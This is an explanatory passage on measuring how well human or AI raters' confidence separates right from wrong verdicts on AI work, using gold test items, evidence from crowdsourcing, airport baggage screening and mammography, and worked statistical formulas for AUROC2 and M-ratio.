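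Comparing the statements is harder in some subjects than in others. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities could rely on a statement that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which an AI system from the company Axiom has proved, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Nobody has to read the proof, but preparing the answer key means checking those definitions. The post's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the most irregular groups.

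The auditor must also ask raters to judge the same claim that Lean will check. If an AI system fills a gap in a written proof while translating it into Lean, the theorem is true but the written proof was incomplete, so a rater who noticed the gap and called the written proof flawed was right.

Many flawed proofs will never get a label from Lean, because a failed attempt to formalize a proof may mean either that the proof is wrong or only that the attempt was poor. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none had Lean code. Labels from Lean therefore come mostly from correct work, so accepting is usually the right verdict. This favours raters who are surer when they accept than when they reject. To balance the set, an auditor needs some proofs known to be wrong, for example from retractions or counterexamples.

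### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Outside mathematics, later evidence usually arrives more slowly and is less clear-cut. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) took 43 ideas for research on language models, 19 from human experts and 24 from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers had already scored the written ideas. Si and colleagues randomly assigned each idea to a researcher interested in its topic, who carried it out and wrote a short paper. New reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas had come from.

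| Average score out of 10 | On paper | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The reviewers who judged the ideas on paper had been much too optimistic about the AI's ideas, and in most cases their scores were only weakly correlated with the later ones. Some knew how little they could tell. One wrote of an AI idea, "This is pretty hard to predict." An audit of confidence would show whether such reviewers had more doubts about the ideas they misjudged.

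To test the first reviewers' confidence, the auditor would have to ask them a question with a definite answer, such as whether the method will beat a named alternative by a stated amount, and how sure they are. The second round of scores can't supply that answer. The new reviewers had seen experimental results, but they were still giving opinions, and they applied stricter standards to the experiments. The outcome also depends on who carries out the idea. Six of the AI's ideas called for human evaluation, but the researchers carrying them out used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out these six did not change the main findings, but a good idea can still get a poor result if it is tested badly.

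These labels take a lot of time and money. The 43 projects took about 4,400 hours of work, and pay came to roughly $2,600 per idea before computing and reviewing costs. Twenty-three of the 66 people who signed up did not finish. Nearly all of them left for personal reasons that probably had little to do with the quality of their ideas, but the researchers stopped one project because its idea was too vague to carry out. If projects with vague ideas are abandoned more often, the labeled ideas are better on average than the ones reviewers judged.

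In ordinary work, the selection is much stronger because companies mainly try the ideas their reviewers liked. Confident rejections are then never tested, so the auditor lacks labels for them and can only calculate a range of possible scores. Trying a few rejected ideas, chosen at random, would provide some of the missing labels.

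## Planted test items compared with real work: crowdsourcing, airport screening and mammography

Later evidence is often slow to arrive, so auditors who can't wait usually use gold items, which are test items with known answers. Raters may find these easier than real work, or recognise them and treat them differently. Crowdsourcing companies, airports and breast-screening services have used such items to test people for years, and researchers have examined how well the results apply to ordinary work.

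### Gold questions that workers recognise

Crowdsourcing platforms pay people to do small tasks, such as deciding whether a web page is spam. The companies that set the tasks mix in gold questions, also called honey pots, whose answers are already known, and use the results to decide whom to retrain or remove. Workers usually can't tell which questions are gold. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) studied what happens when workers are told how they did on each gold question. When people drew boxes around faces in photographs, the best version of this feedback improved accuracy by about 7%. That improvement is awkward for an audit, because the feedback changes the accuracy the audit is meant to measure.

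Gold questions are expensive, so companies use few of them. For tasks such as estimating a product's price, Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. A worker who labels 400 items would see 20 gold questions. To reach the 100 trials that Rahnev recommends for comparing people's confidence scores, a worker would have to label 10,000 items.

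With a small pool, the same questions also keep coming back, and workers notice. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms*, warn that workers discuss gold questions and learn the answers, so they do misleadingly well on the test while making mistakes in their real work. Companies therefore have to replace the questions often. Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a browser plug-in that pools information from workers to flag likely gold questions, and found that its users spent more time on the flagged ones.

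Recognising gold items can inflate a rater's confidence score as well as their accuracy. Suppose a rater's confidence on unrecognised items doesn't distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones, and they give half of each with high confidence. Among 100 gold items, the rater recognises 40 and answers them correctly with high confidence. They get 40 of the other 60 right and 20 wrong. High confidence now accompanies 60 of the 80 right verdicts (75%) and 10 of the 20 wrong ones (50%), so the two-level formula gives an AUROC2 of 0.63 instead of 0.5.

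### Differences that appear only on hard questions

Easy gold questions do little to distinguish good workers from bad ones, even when nobody recognises them. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2014) analysed logs of 250,000 answers from 3,000 workers to 2,700 questions in 20 tasks on Microsoft's internal crowdsourcing platform. Each question had at least 50 answers because Microsoft had used it for training or quality control. The researchers sorted the workers into nine equal groups by error rate, and the questions into nine groups by difficulty. The table shows how much higher the error rates of the middle and worst groups of workers were than that of the best group.

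| Questions | Middle group of workers | Worst group of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest ninth | +1 point | +4 points |
| Third easiest | +4 | +20 |
| Middle | +12 | +36 |
| Third hardest | +18 | +47 |
| Hardest ninth | +29 | +50 |

Abraham and colleagues published only these differences, because the underlying error rates were commercially sensitive. With some invented rates that fit the table, it is possible to work out how many gold questions an auditor would need. If two workers have error rates e₁ and e₂ and each answers n questions, the gap between them is twice its standard error when:

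n = 4 × [e₁(1 − e₁) + e₂(1 − e₂)] ÷ (e₂ − e₁)²

If the good worker gets 1% of the easiest questions wrong and the bad one 5%, n is about 144. If they get 20% and 70% of the hardest questions wrong, n is only 6.

The real gap on hard questions may be somewhat smaller than in the table. The researchers counted the majority's answer as correct, and on hard questions the majority is often narrow and could be wrong. They also used the same answers to sort the workers and to compare them, so bad luck put some workers in the worst group. Neither problem is likely to explain a rise from 4 points to 50. The analysis covers only accuracy, so it can't show whether good and bad workers also differ more in metacognitive sensitivity on hard questions.

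### Artificial bombs in real luggage

Airport screeners examine X-ray images of passengers' bags and decide which bags need a closer look. Real bombs and guns turn up so rarely that nobody could measure a screener's performance on them. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software blends a stored X-ray of a weapon into the live image of a passenger's bag. The system gives the screener feedback and records a hit or a miss. At many airports under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

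Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images from a European airport. After correcting for how they had sampled the images, they found that screeners considered 34% unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or lay at an odd angle to everything around it. In others, the scenario made no sense, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Screeners found 65% of the images of loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images of bags and suitcases.

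The researchers expect unrealistic threats to be easier to spot, which would make the hit rate overstate the share of real threats that screeners would find. The average hit rate at this airport was 88%. Even if screeners had caught all of the 34% of images that were unrealistic, they would have caught (88 − 34) ÷ 66 = 82% of the realistic ones, so the unrealistic images raised the hit rate by at most about six points. But a realistic-looking threat may still be easier to find than one an attacker has carefully hidden.

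Riz à Porta and colleagues are more optimistic about using the hit rate to compare screeners, because earlier research found that screeners who do well on projected threats also do well on a certification test. This is reasonable evidence that the system measures a real skill, but weaker evidence about how well screeners detect real threats, since the certification test also consists of items with known answers.

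A hit rate also leaves out false alarms. One screener might catch 88% of the projected threats and stop 9% of harmless bags, while another catches 80% and stops 5%. Both have a d′ of about 2.5, so they are equally good at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, but the second could fall below the minimum hit rate and have to retrain. The hit rate also doesn't measure confidence. An airport could ask screeners how sure they were of each decision, but to score the answers fairly it would also need to include ordinary bags and search them to confirm what was inside, just as the DeepFact test needed more true claims.

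### Rare targets

Threat image projection is also meant to make threats less rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for a target. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that they missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Several other groups have replicated the effect.

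People seem to adjust to rare targets mainly by changing their threshold. They become less willing to call an ambiguous image a target, and they stop searching sooner, so false alarms tend to fall as misses rise. Fleck and Mitroff proposed instead that people miss rare targets because they get used to answering "no" and respond before they can stop themselves. The difference matters for an audit of confidence because someone who has pressed the wrong button often knows it at once and would report low confidence, while someone who stopped searching too early may feel sure that nothing was there.

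Raters may still miss a particular kind of flaw if it is rare, even when flaws are common overall. Mitroff and Biggs analysed a baggage-search game with 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to see. Still, a rater who repeatedly meets the same few kinds of planted error could learn to look for those and overlook others.

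Gold items with many planted errors can thus change how raters behave on all items, including real ones. In the DeepFact study, the planted errors raised the share of false claims in the students' work from 27% to about 41%. That change is much smaller than the laboratory changes, but the students also knew that the work contained hidden tests.

Merely expecting more errors may have less effect. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, researchers told radiologists to expect different numbers of abnormal images, such as 9 or 15. When they expected more abnormal images, they looked at each image longer and moved their eyes around it more, but their accuracy did not change significantly.

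### The same mammograms in the clinic and in a test

Screening mammograms are X-rays of women without symptoms, and a radiologist decides whether to recall each woman for further tests. Fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, so even a busy radiologist sees few cases in a year. Test sets include many more cancers, which makes it faster to assess radiologists. Researchers can check whether this changes radiologists' performance by giving them the same images in a test set and in routine screening.

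Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that did not to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. The images were added over nine months, under made-up names. Each went to one radiologist, who found out it was a test only when trying to file an abnormal report. Nobody reported recognising a test image. Even with the added images, cancers made up only about 1% of the work. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 images in a single session of about three hours.

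The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the test session. Their false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the test session, though that difference could be due to chance. All six radiologists in the test session found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

These figures give a d′ of 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the test. With only one clinical reading of each image, the difference could be due to chance, so the results are consistent with a change in threshold and no change in skill. The test also differed from the clinic in that the radiologists knew it was an experiment and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful.

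Other comparisons give different results. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine radiologists reread mammograms they had once read in the clinic, mixed with others new to them. The radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic (P = 0.035), and their results there varied less from person to person (P < 0.01). In *Screening Mammography*, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) also had ten Australian readers reread their own images, but these readers did slightly better in the test than in the clinic.

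| Study | Who read the images | Clinic compared with test |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | 14 radiologists in the clinic, six of them in the test | More cancers missed in the clinic (30% against 12%) |
| Gur and colleagues | Nine radiologists, each rereading their own images | Better and less variable in the clinic |
| Soh and colleagues | Ten readers, each rereading their own images | Slightly worse in the clinic, mostly not significant |

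Soh and colleagues point out that the radiologists in Gur's study had software to help them find cancers in the clinic but not in the laboratory, which could explain why they did better in the clinic. Soh's own result has a weakness too, because each reader's set was meant to include ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, although the researchers couldn't always find ten misses. This fixed the clinical hit rate at around half, which is probably lower than these experts' usual rate. If some of the misses were bad luck, the readers would catch more cancers the second time even if the setting made no difference.

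Soh and colleagues call the agreement between clinic and test "reasonable". Kendall's W was 0.72 to 0.73 when readers could see each woman's earlier mammograms and 0.69 when they couldn't. W can make agreement look stronger than it is, because it equals 0.5 for two unrelated sets of ratings. The usual rank correlation, 2W − 1, was about 0.45 with the earlier mammograms and 0.38 without. But when another group of readers judged the same images twice under identical test conditions, W was only 0.77, a correlation of 0.54, so much of the disagreement between clinic and test is ordinary inconsistency.

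### Who is good in the test and who is good in the clinic

A test could give the wrong hit rate for every rater and still identify the best and worst ones. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) compared the test results of 83 American radiologists with their performance in the clinic. Each radiologist read one of four sets of 109 mammograms, and 48 of them read a fifth set about two years later.

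In the clinic, the radiologists caught 87% of cancers on average and correctly cleared 91% of healthy women. On the test sets, they caught 72–83% and cleared 62–69%. Harder images probably explain most of the drop. The radiologists who originally read these same mammograms in the clinic, mostly from outside the study, caught 73–83% of the cancers and cleared 47–62% of the healthy women.

Radiologists' rankings on the test sets were a poor guide to their rankings in the clinic. Across all five sets, the correlation between test and clinic was 0.15 for hit rates (recalling women whom a panel of experts would also have recalled) and 0.14 for clearing healthy women. Neither was significantly above zero. On the two sets that had fewer cancers (15 instead of 30) and more subtle ones, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.24. On the sets with 30 cancers, they were close to zero.

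Low correlations are partly a result of small numbers. Even if the test measured exactly the right skill, luck would affect both scores:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability in the clinic × reliability in the test)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. The clinical hit rates rested on an average of 26 cancers per radiologist. If radiologists' true hit rates average 87% in the clinic and 75% in the test, with a standard deviation of 8 points in both, reliability is about 0.60 for the clinical rates, 0.34 for a test with 15 cancers and 0.51 for one with 30. Even if true hit rates in the test and the clinic were perfectly correlated, the measured correlation would be only 0.45 with 15 test cancers and 0.55 with 30.

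The 0.46 correlation on the harder sets could therefore reflect a strong relationship, although its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.69. The result for the sets with 30 cancers is more puzzling, because more cancers should have made the scores more reliable. Only 26 radiologists were in that comparison of hit rates, so it may have missed a moderate correlation by chance. Miglioretti and colleagues suggest that obvious cancers don't help separate good radiologists from bad ones, which fits the Microsoft data, but they have no clear explanation for the effect of having fewer cancers.

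The earlier studies they review also found moderate correlations at best between test results and clinical performance, and differed on which skills carry over. Rutter and Taplin tested 27 radiologists and found a correlation of 0.41 for clearing healthy women but none for catching cancers. A later study of 20 radiologists by Soh and colleagues found correlations of 0.30 to 0.57 between clinical records and two test measures of finding cancers, but none for clearing healthy women on the test. Scott and colleagues found correlations of 0.29 to 0.41 on several measures among 39 British readers.

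Evans and colleagues avoided many of these problems by slipping test images into the clinic, and they suggest making this a routine form of quality control. But each radiologist saw only about eight test images in nine months, and at that rate collecting 100 per person would take more than nine years. Adding them faster would make cancers noticeably more common, and the radiologists might change their behaviour. An auditor of AI work has an easier job if flaws are already common. If a fifth of the real outputs are flawed, the auditor can add any number of gold items without changing the overall flaw rate, as long as a fifth of those are flawed too.

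### Ratings of suspicion

Most of these mammography results concern accuracy alone. Soh and colleagues used what they call confidence scores, from 1 for "return to routine screening" to 4 for "malignant", but these describe how suspicious the breast looks rather than how sure the reader is of the decision. Readers give a 1 whether they are certain that a breast is healthy or have serious doubts but decide against a recall. The scores could show whether readers are surer of their correct recalls than of their false alarms, but not whether they have doubts about the cancers they miss.

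Miglioretti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gur and colleagues also studied confidence. Fourteen radiologists read sets of chest images with five rates of lung abnormalities. The rate did not affect how well their ratings separated abnormal images from normal ones, but they were more confident that an abnormality was present when the set contained fewer abnormalities. These ratings again measured confidence about the image, not about the verdict, so the experiment leaves open whether metacognitive sensitivity stays the same. It does show that a confidence cut-off chosen on a test full of planted errors could send a different share of the work for a second look once errors are rare.

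## How easier or more checkable gold items distort the score

Gold items are often easier than real work, and their flaws are often easier to check. Both differences tend to raise AUROC2. Easier items give the rater more information to base confidence on, an effect that statistics can partly correct. Checkable flaws also give the rater clues that some real flaws never give, and no calculation on gold items can correct for that.

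### Easy items raise AUROC2 on their own

Signal detection theory predicts how much difficulty matters. If a rater has perfect metacognition (an M-ratio of 1) and a threshold halfway between the two bell curves, so that they are right equally often on flawed and correct outputs, their share of right verdicts is p = Φ(d′/2). Here Φ, the reverse of z, turns a distance in standard deviations into a share of the bell curve.

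Now pick one flawed and one correct output at random. The flawed one gives the stronger impression of being flawed with probability Φ(d′/√2), because the difference between the two impressions averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2. The rater's verdicts on the pair lead to the same probability:

- Both verdicts are right, with probability p². The flawed output is above the threshold and the correct one below it, so the flawed one always looks worse.
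- One verdict is right and one wrong, with probability 2p(1 − p). Both impressions lie on the same side of the threshold, and the flawed output looks worse exactly when the right verdict is the more confident. The chance of that is AUROC2.
- Both verdicts are wrong, with probability (1 − p)². The flawed output never looks worse.

Adding these up gives Φ(d′/√2) = p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUROC2, and therefore:

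AUROC2 = [Φ(d′/√2) − p²] ÷ [2p(1 − p)]

For d′ = 2, p is 0.841 and Φ(1.414) is 0.921, so AUROC2 is (0.921 − 0.708) ÷ 0.267 = 0.80. For d′ = 1, AUROC2 is (0.760 − 0.478) ÷ 0.427 = 0.66.

| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC2 with perfect metacognition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

An auditor who tests this rater on gold items with a d′ of 2 will report a score of 0.80. If the real work has a d′ of 1, the rater will be more confident in the right verdict than in the wrong one in only two out of three pairs, even though the rater uses the available information perfectly in both settings.

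Li and Steyvers use a similar-looking formula for the area, Φ(d/√2), which can cause confusion because their d is the distance between a rater's confidence when right and when wrong. Substituting a d′ of 2 for their d gives 0.92, which measures how well the rater's impressions separate flawed outputs from correct ones.

### What M-ratio corrects

M-ratio compares a rater with an ideal observer who faces items of the same difficulty. Suppose one rater has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.5 on easy items, while another scores 1 on both measures on hard items. Replacing d′ with meta-d′ in the formula gives an AUROC2 of 0.73 for the first rater and 0.66 for the second, so the first looks better. But the first rater's M-ratio is 0.75 and the second's is 1, so the second makes fuller use of the evidence.

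Language models show the same effect. Across the nine combinations of model and task that Servajean and Servajean tested, AUROC2 tended to be higher when d′ was higher (rank correlation 0.9). GPT-5's AUROC2 differed significantly between the three tasks, but its M-ratio did not.

A company deciding which verdicts to trust still needs to know the rater's AUROC2 on its own work, because confidence separates right from wrong verdicts less well on hard items, even if the rater's metacognition is perfect. An auditor can estimate this AUROC2 from the rater's M-ratio on gold items and accuracy on a labelled sample of real items. If an unbiased rater is right on 69% of the sample, d′ is about 1. With an M-ratio of 0.8, meta-d′ is 0.8 and the predicted AUROC2 is 0.63. The prediction assumes that M-ratio is the same on gold and real items, which may be wrong.

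M-ratio depends somewhat on difficulty. In *Measuring metacognitive performance*, Guggenmos (2021) found that M-ratio fell by about 0.08 for each extra unit of d′ in a large public collection of confidence experiments. In simulations where noise affected confidence reports, it dropped towards zero as performance approached chance. A rater could therefore have a lower M-ratio on a very hard real task than on the gold items, even if their metacognition were no worse.

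A change of task is a bigger concern than a change of difficulty. Rahnev argues that metacognitive ability should stay the same when an image only becomes fainter, but that this reasoning applies less readily when the task changes. Comparing an edited sentence with its cited paper is a different task from searching a whole field for evidence. In Servajean and Servajean's study, Mistral-Medium-2508's M-ratio on the sentiment task differed from its M-ratios on the other two tasks by 0.13 and 0.20.

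A set that mixes easy and hard items also inflates the scores. Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, give the example of a test in which half the images are invisible and half are obvious. People get 75% right, and they know which half they guessed. If they report low confidence on the invisible images and high confidence on the obvious ones, their AUROC2 is 0.83. If every item had the same intermediate difficulty and accuracy were still 75%, an ideal observer would score only 0.71.

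The effect also appears with much smaller differences in difficulty. Rahnev and Fleming reanalysed data from 31 people who judged the contrast of visual patterns while software kept adjusting the difficulty. Using all 500 trials per person, instead of only those at their most common contrast, raised AUROC2 by 0.034 and M-ratio by 0.178, while d′ hardly changed. A gold set that combines trivial checks with very subtle errors could therefore inflate raters' scores even if its average difficulty matched the real work.

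M-ratio is also noisy. When Rahnev compared the same people's scores on different days, its reliability was only 0.23 with 100 trials and 0.42 with 400. An auditor can use it to check whether difficulty explains a difference between two groups or sets of items, but it is a poor basis for ranking individual raters.

### Mistakes that feel like right verdicts

A rater usually has some doubt about an item that is merely hard, but some flaws raise no doubt, such as an invented detail that fits everything the rater believes. Let u be the share of a rater's wrong verdicts on real items that have the same distribution of confidence as right verdicts. The rest are detectable because the rater is less sure of them, as with wrong verdicts on gold items. Let A be the AUROC2 on these detectable mistakes.

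To calculate AUROC2 on the real items, pick a right and a wrong verdict at random. With probability 1 − u the mistake is detectable, and the right verdict has the higher confidence with probability A. With probability u both confidence ratings come from the same spread, so the chance is one half. If confidence in right verdicts is the same on gold and real items:

AUROC2 on real items = (1 − u)A + 0.5u

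With A = 0.80 and u = 0.5, AUROC2 is 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. This is almost the same drop as from halving d′, but M-ratio on the gold items does not reveal it. If the real items are also harder, so that A is only 0.66, AUROC2 falls to 0.58.

Venkat and Anjali's audit of a database system suggests u can be large. The system's confidence score had an AUROC2 of 0.76 on planted errors and 0.54 on natural ones, and its confidence in right answers was nearly the same in both sets. The formula then gives u = (0.76 − 0.54) ÷ (0.76 − 0.5) = 0.85. The true share could be lower, because some of the natural errors may be mislabelled.

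The formula assumes that the undetectable mistakes get the same confidence as right verdicts. If the auditor knows nothing about the rater's confidence in them, only limits are possible. At worst, the rater is surer of every one of these mistakes than of any right verdict, so they contribute nothing. At best, the rater is less sure of each one than of any right verdict, and they contribute their full share:

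(1 − u)A ≤ AUROC2 on real items ≤ (1 − u)A + u

With A = 0.80 and u = 0.5, the range is 0.40 to 0.90, from worse than chance to excellent. The top is implausible for mistakes that give no warning, because the rater would need some reason to doubt them. For the score to reach the bottom, the rater would have to find the mistakes more convincing than correct answers.

The law, surgery and Lojban experiment is mild evidence against the bottom of the range, because raters without the research questions gained less confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers (about 1.26 in log-odds) than in its right ones (1.98). These averages don't determine u, because confidence might have risen by 1.26 for every wrong answer, or by 1.98 for half of them, as it did for right answers, and by 0.54 for the other half.

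Confidence in right verdicts can change too. Recchia and colleagues found that raters who received the research questions gained as much confidence in wrong answers as other raters did, but less in right ones, which narrowed the gap from 0.72 to about 0.50. If raters get help on real work but not on the gold items, or the reverse, AUROC2 could therefore change even if their mistakes stay the same.

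### Why gold items cannot reveal u

A rater's gold results can be the same for very different values of u on real work. In the example below, the rater is highly confident in 75% of right verdicts, 15% of detectable mistakes and 75% of undetectable mistakes.

| | Gold items | Real work, case 1 | Real work, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Share of mistakes that are undetectable (u) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
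| Verdicts with high confidence | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| AUROC2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The auditor sees the same first column in both cases, so M-ratio, calibration error and any other score calculated from it will also be the same. More gold items would make the 0.80 more precise but wouldn't show which case is true.

The ratings on real work don't help either until someone labels the items. The rater is highly confident in 63% of verdicts in both cases, because the extra confident mistakes in case 2 replace confident correct verdicts. An auditor might even take the matching 63% as a sign that the gold items are representative.

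### Reweighting gold items to resemble real ones

If gold and real work contain the same kinds of item in different proportions, the auditor can give more weight to the kinds that are too rare among the gold items. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives the standard weight, which for an audit is:

weight for a kind of item = its share of real work ÷ its share of the gold set

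This works only if every kind of item in the real work also appears in the gold set, because otherwise the auditor would have to divide by zero.

A gold set might contain items with three kinds of flaw. If the rater's confidence in right verdicts doesn't depend on the kind of item, the set's AUROC2 is the average of the AUROC2 values for each kind, weighted by each kind's share of the rater's mistakes.

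| Flaw behind the mistake | AUROC2 for this kind | Share of mistakes on gold items | Share of mistakes on real items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A changed number | 0.90 | 60% | 10% |
| A dropped qualifier | 0.65 | 40% | 40% |
| A claim that no available evidence can settle | Unknown | 0% | 50% |

The gold score is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.80. In the real work, qualifiers cause four times as many mistakes as numbers, so reweighting these two kinds gives 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.70. This is a better estimate for the half of the mistakes that it covers. That half contributes 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35 to AUROC2 for all the work, and the other half could add anything from 0 to 0.5, so the total lies between 0.35 and 0.85.

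Reporting 0.70 for everything would answer a different question without saying so. *DOLCE* (2025) makes this point about common remedies in causal inference, such as trimming the data, which usually give a stable estimate for a different population. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) describes the same problem in HIV trials that admit only patients whose count of CD4 immune cells is above or below some level. Even a perfect model of the treatment's effect on those patients contains no information about the excluded ones. Extending the result to them requires an assumption, which an auditor should state.

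*Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* considers diagnostic studies in which nobody verifies the disease status of any patient who tested negative on both of two tests. It calls this "extreme verification bias" and concludes that the tests' true and false positive rates cannot be estimated. A company that checks only the outputs its raters reject is in a similar position, because it never discovers the flawed outputs they accept.

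Even when every kind of item has some labels, reweighting is unreliable if the labels are few. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, so each represents ten people. If five of the 40 have cancer, the corrected estimate is that the scan catches 57% of cancers, but if only one does, the estimate is 87%.

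They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which the true area under the curve was 0.75. When about 10% of the people had a definitive test, mostly those with high screening results, five repetitions gave corrected estimates between 0.55 and 0.85. The correction was right on average, but any single study could be far off. When 60% had the definitive test, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.71 and 0.79.

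After reweighting to match the real mix of true and false claims, an average over the 143 hidden claims in the DeepFact study would be only about as precise as an average over 42 equally weighted claims.

Auditors can weight gold items by visible features such as topic, length or number of citations, but not by kind of flaw, because they would first have to find the flaws in the real work. If two claims have the same topic and length but only one can be checked, the checkable one will end up in the gold set and represent both. Cronin and Vickers's correction requires that only the test result affected who was verified. An audit needs a similar assumption, that among items with the same visible features, whether an item can be checked is unrelated to the rater's confidence. That assumption is probably false for hard-to-verify work.

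### Matching gold items to the real work

An auditor can avoid extreme weights by choosing gold items that roughly match a small labelled sample of real work in how often raters are right and in the spread from easy to hard. The share of flawed outputs should also be similar, as the hypothetical rater in the DeepFact section showed. That share makes no difference for the unbiased rater in the derivation above, but real raters often trust their rejections more than their acceptances, or the reverse.

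Gold items should appear throughout the rater's work too. In their pilot, Huang and colleagues saw annotators' attention fade over long sessions. If most gold items came early, the score would mostly measure how raters perform when fresh, even though they do much of the real work when tired.

Matching accuracy removes most of the distortion from difficulty but does not address u. Raters could be right on 70% of the items in each of two sets, where one set consists of unclear cases that make them hesitate and the other mixes obvious cases with convincing errors. AUROC2 would then differ greatly between the sets despite their equal accuracy.

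### Errors planted to fool raters

An auditor can try to include convincing errors by asking people to write flaws that others will miss and keeping only those that succeed. This is better than using careless, obvious mistakes, but it can easily leave errors that are too hard to spot.

Suppose 80% of errors are ordinary and 20% are convincing, among both the drafted errors and the real ones. Raters miss 25% of the ordinary errors and 90% of the convincing ones. The table covers only these missed errors, not correct outputs that raters wrongly reject. A is 0.80, and raters are as confident when they miss a convincing error as when they are right.

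| | All drafted errors, as in real work | Only errors that a pilot rater missed |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing errors in the set | 20% | 47% |
| Errors that new raters miss | 38% | 56% |
| Share of misses that are undetectable (u) | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| AUROC2 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

Keeping only the errors that a pilot rater missed makes raters look worse than they are on real work. Keeping only those missed *with high confidence* would lower the score further. In practice, planted errors can make the score too low or too high, since OpenAI's planted bugs were harder to find than its natural ones and Mahmud's were easier.

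A score on adversarial items isn't a worst case, because the people who write the errors can only plant flaws they can think of and confirm. Real work may contain convincing flaws that nobody has thought of, and a rater could be even more confident about those. Adversarial items are useful for finding out which errors fool a rater and for comparing raters on the same errors, but they don't show how often such errors occur.

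### Spending heavily on a random sample of real items

To learn about u, an auditor has to label some real items, chosen at random instead of for convenience. Each label should rest on far more work than the rater could do, such as independent answers from several specialists, a new experiment or a calculation by another method.

The sample doesn't have to be huge to be useful. In case 2 above, 100 labelled real items would contain about 60 right verdicts and 40 wrong ones. The standard error of AUROC2 would be:

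½ × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 60 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 40) = 0.05

Here 0.75 is the share of right verdicts given with high confidence, and 0.45 is the same share for wrong verdicts. The 95% interval around 0.65 runs from about 0.56 to 0.74, so it excludes the gold score of 0.80. The estimate of u is much rougher. Its interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.8 even if A were known exactly.

If the auditor mainly wants to know whether the gold score is too high, starting with confident verdicts takes less work, because undetectable mistakes tend to be among them. In case 1, 5% of the rater's confident verdicts are wrong, compared with 29% in case 2, so fifty random confident verdicts would contain about two mistakes in case 1 and about 14 in case 2. Calculating AUROC2 also requires a random sample of the unconfident verdicts.

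Paying for a label doesn't guarantee that it is correct. Huang and colleagues compared their fact-checking agent with ExpertQA, an older dataset in which experts had rated sentences from AI answers. The agent disagreed with 90 of 200 labels. The researchers judged that 14 of those 90 sentences, such as advice to narrow down a question, could not be checked. Experts rejudged 30 of the others without seeing the old label or the agent's verdict, and agreed with the agent on 28. Nobody rechecked the 110 labels the agent agreed with, but the results show that an expert's label on a real item can be much less reliable than the answer to a planted one.

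Some sampled items will remain unsettled, and leaving them out can hide the mistakes the auditor is looking for. Suppose experts settle 80 of 100 sampled items. The rater was right on 56 of these, with high confidence on 42, and wrong on 24, with high confidence on nine. AUROC2 for the settled items is therefore 0.69. Of the rater's 20 verdicts on unsettled items, 12 had high confidence. If those 12 are right and the other eight are wrong, AUROC2 for all 100 items is 0.76. If those 12 are wrong and the other eight are right, it is 0.54. The auditor should report the range from 0.54 to 0.76 along with the 0.69.

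For most audits, it is sensible to combine well-matched gold items, which can provide the hundred or more verdicts needed to compare raters, with an expensive random sample, which can test whether the gold score holds for real work. If all the raters judge the same sample, they share its cost, but also its limited number of errors.

### The cases compared

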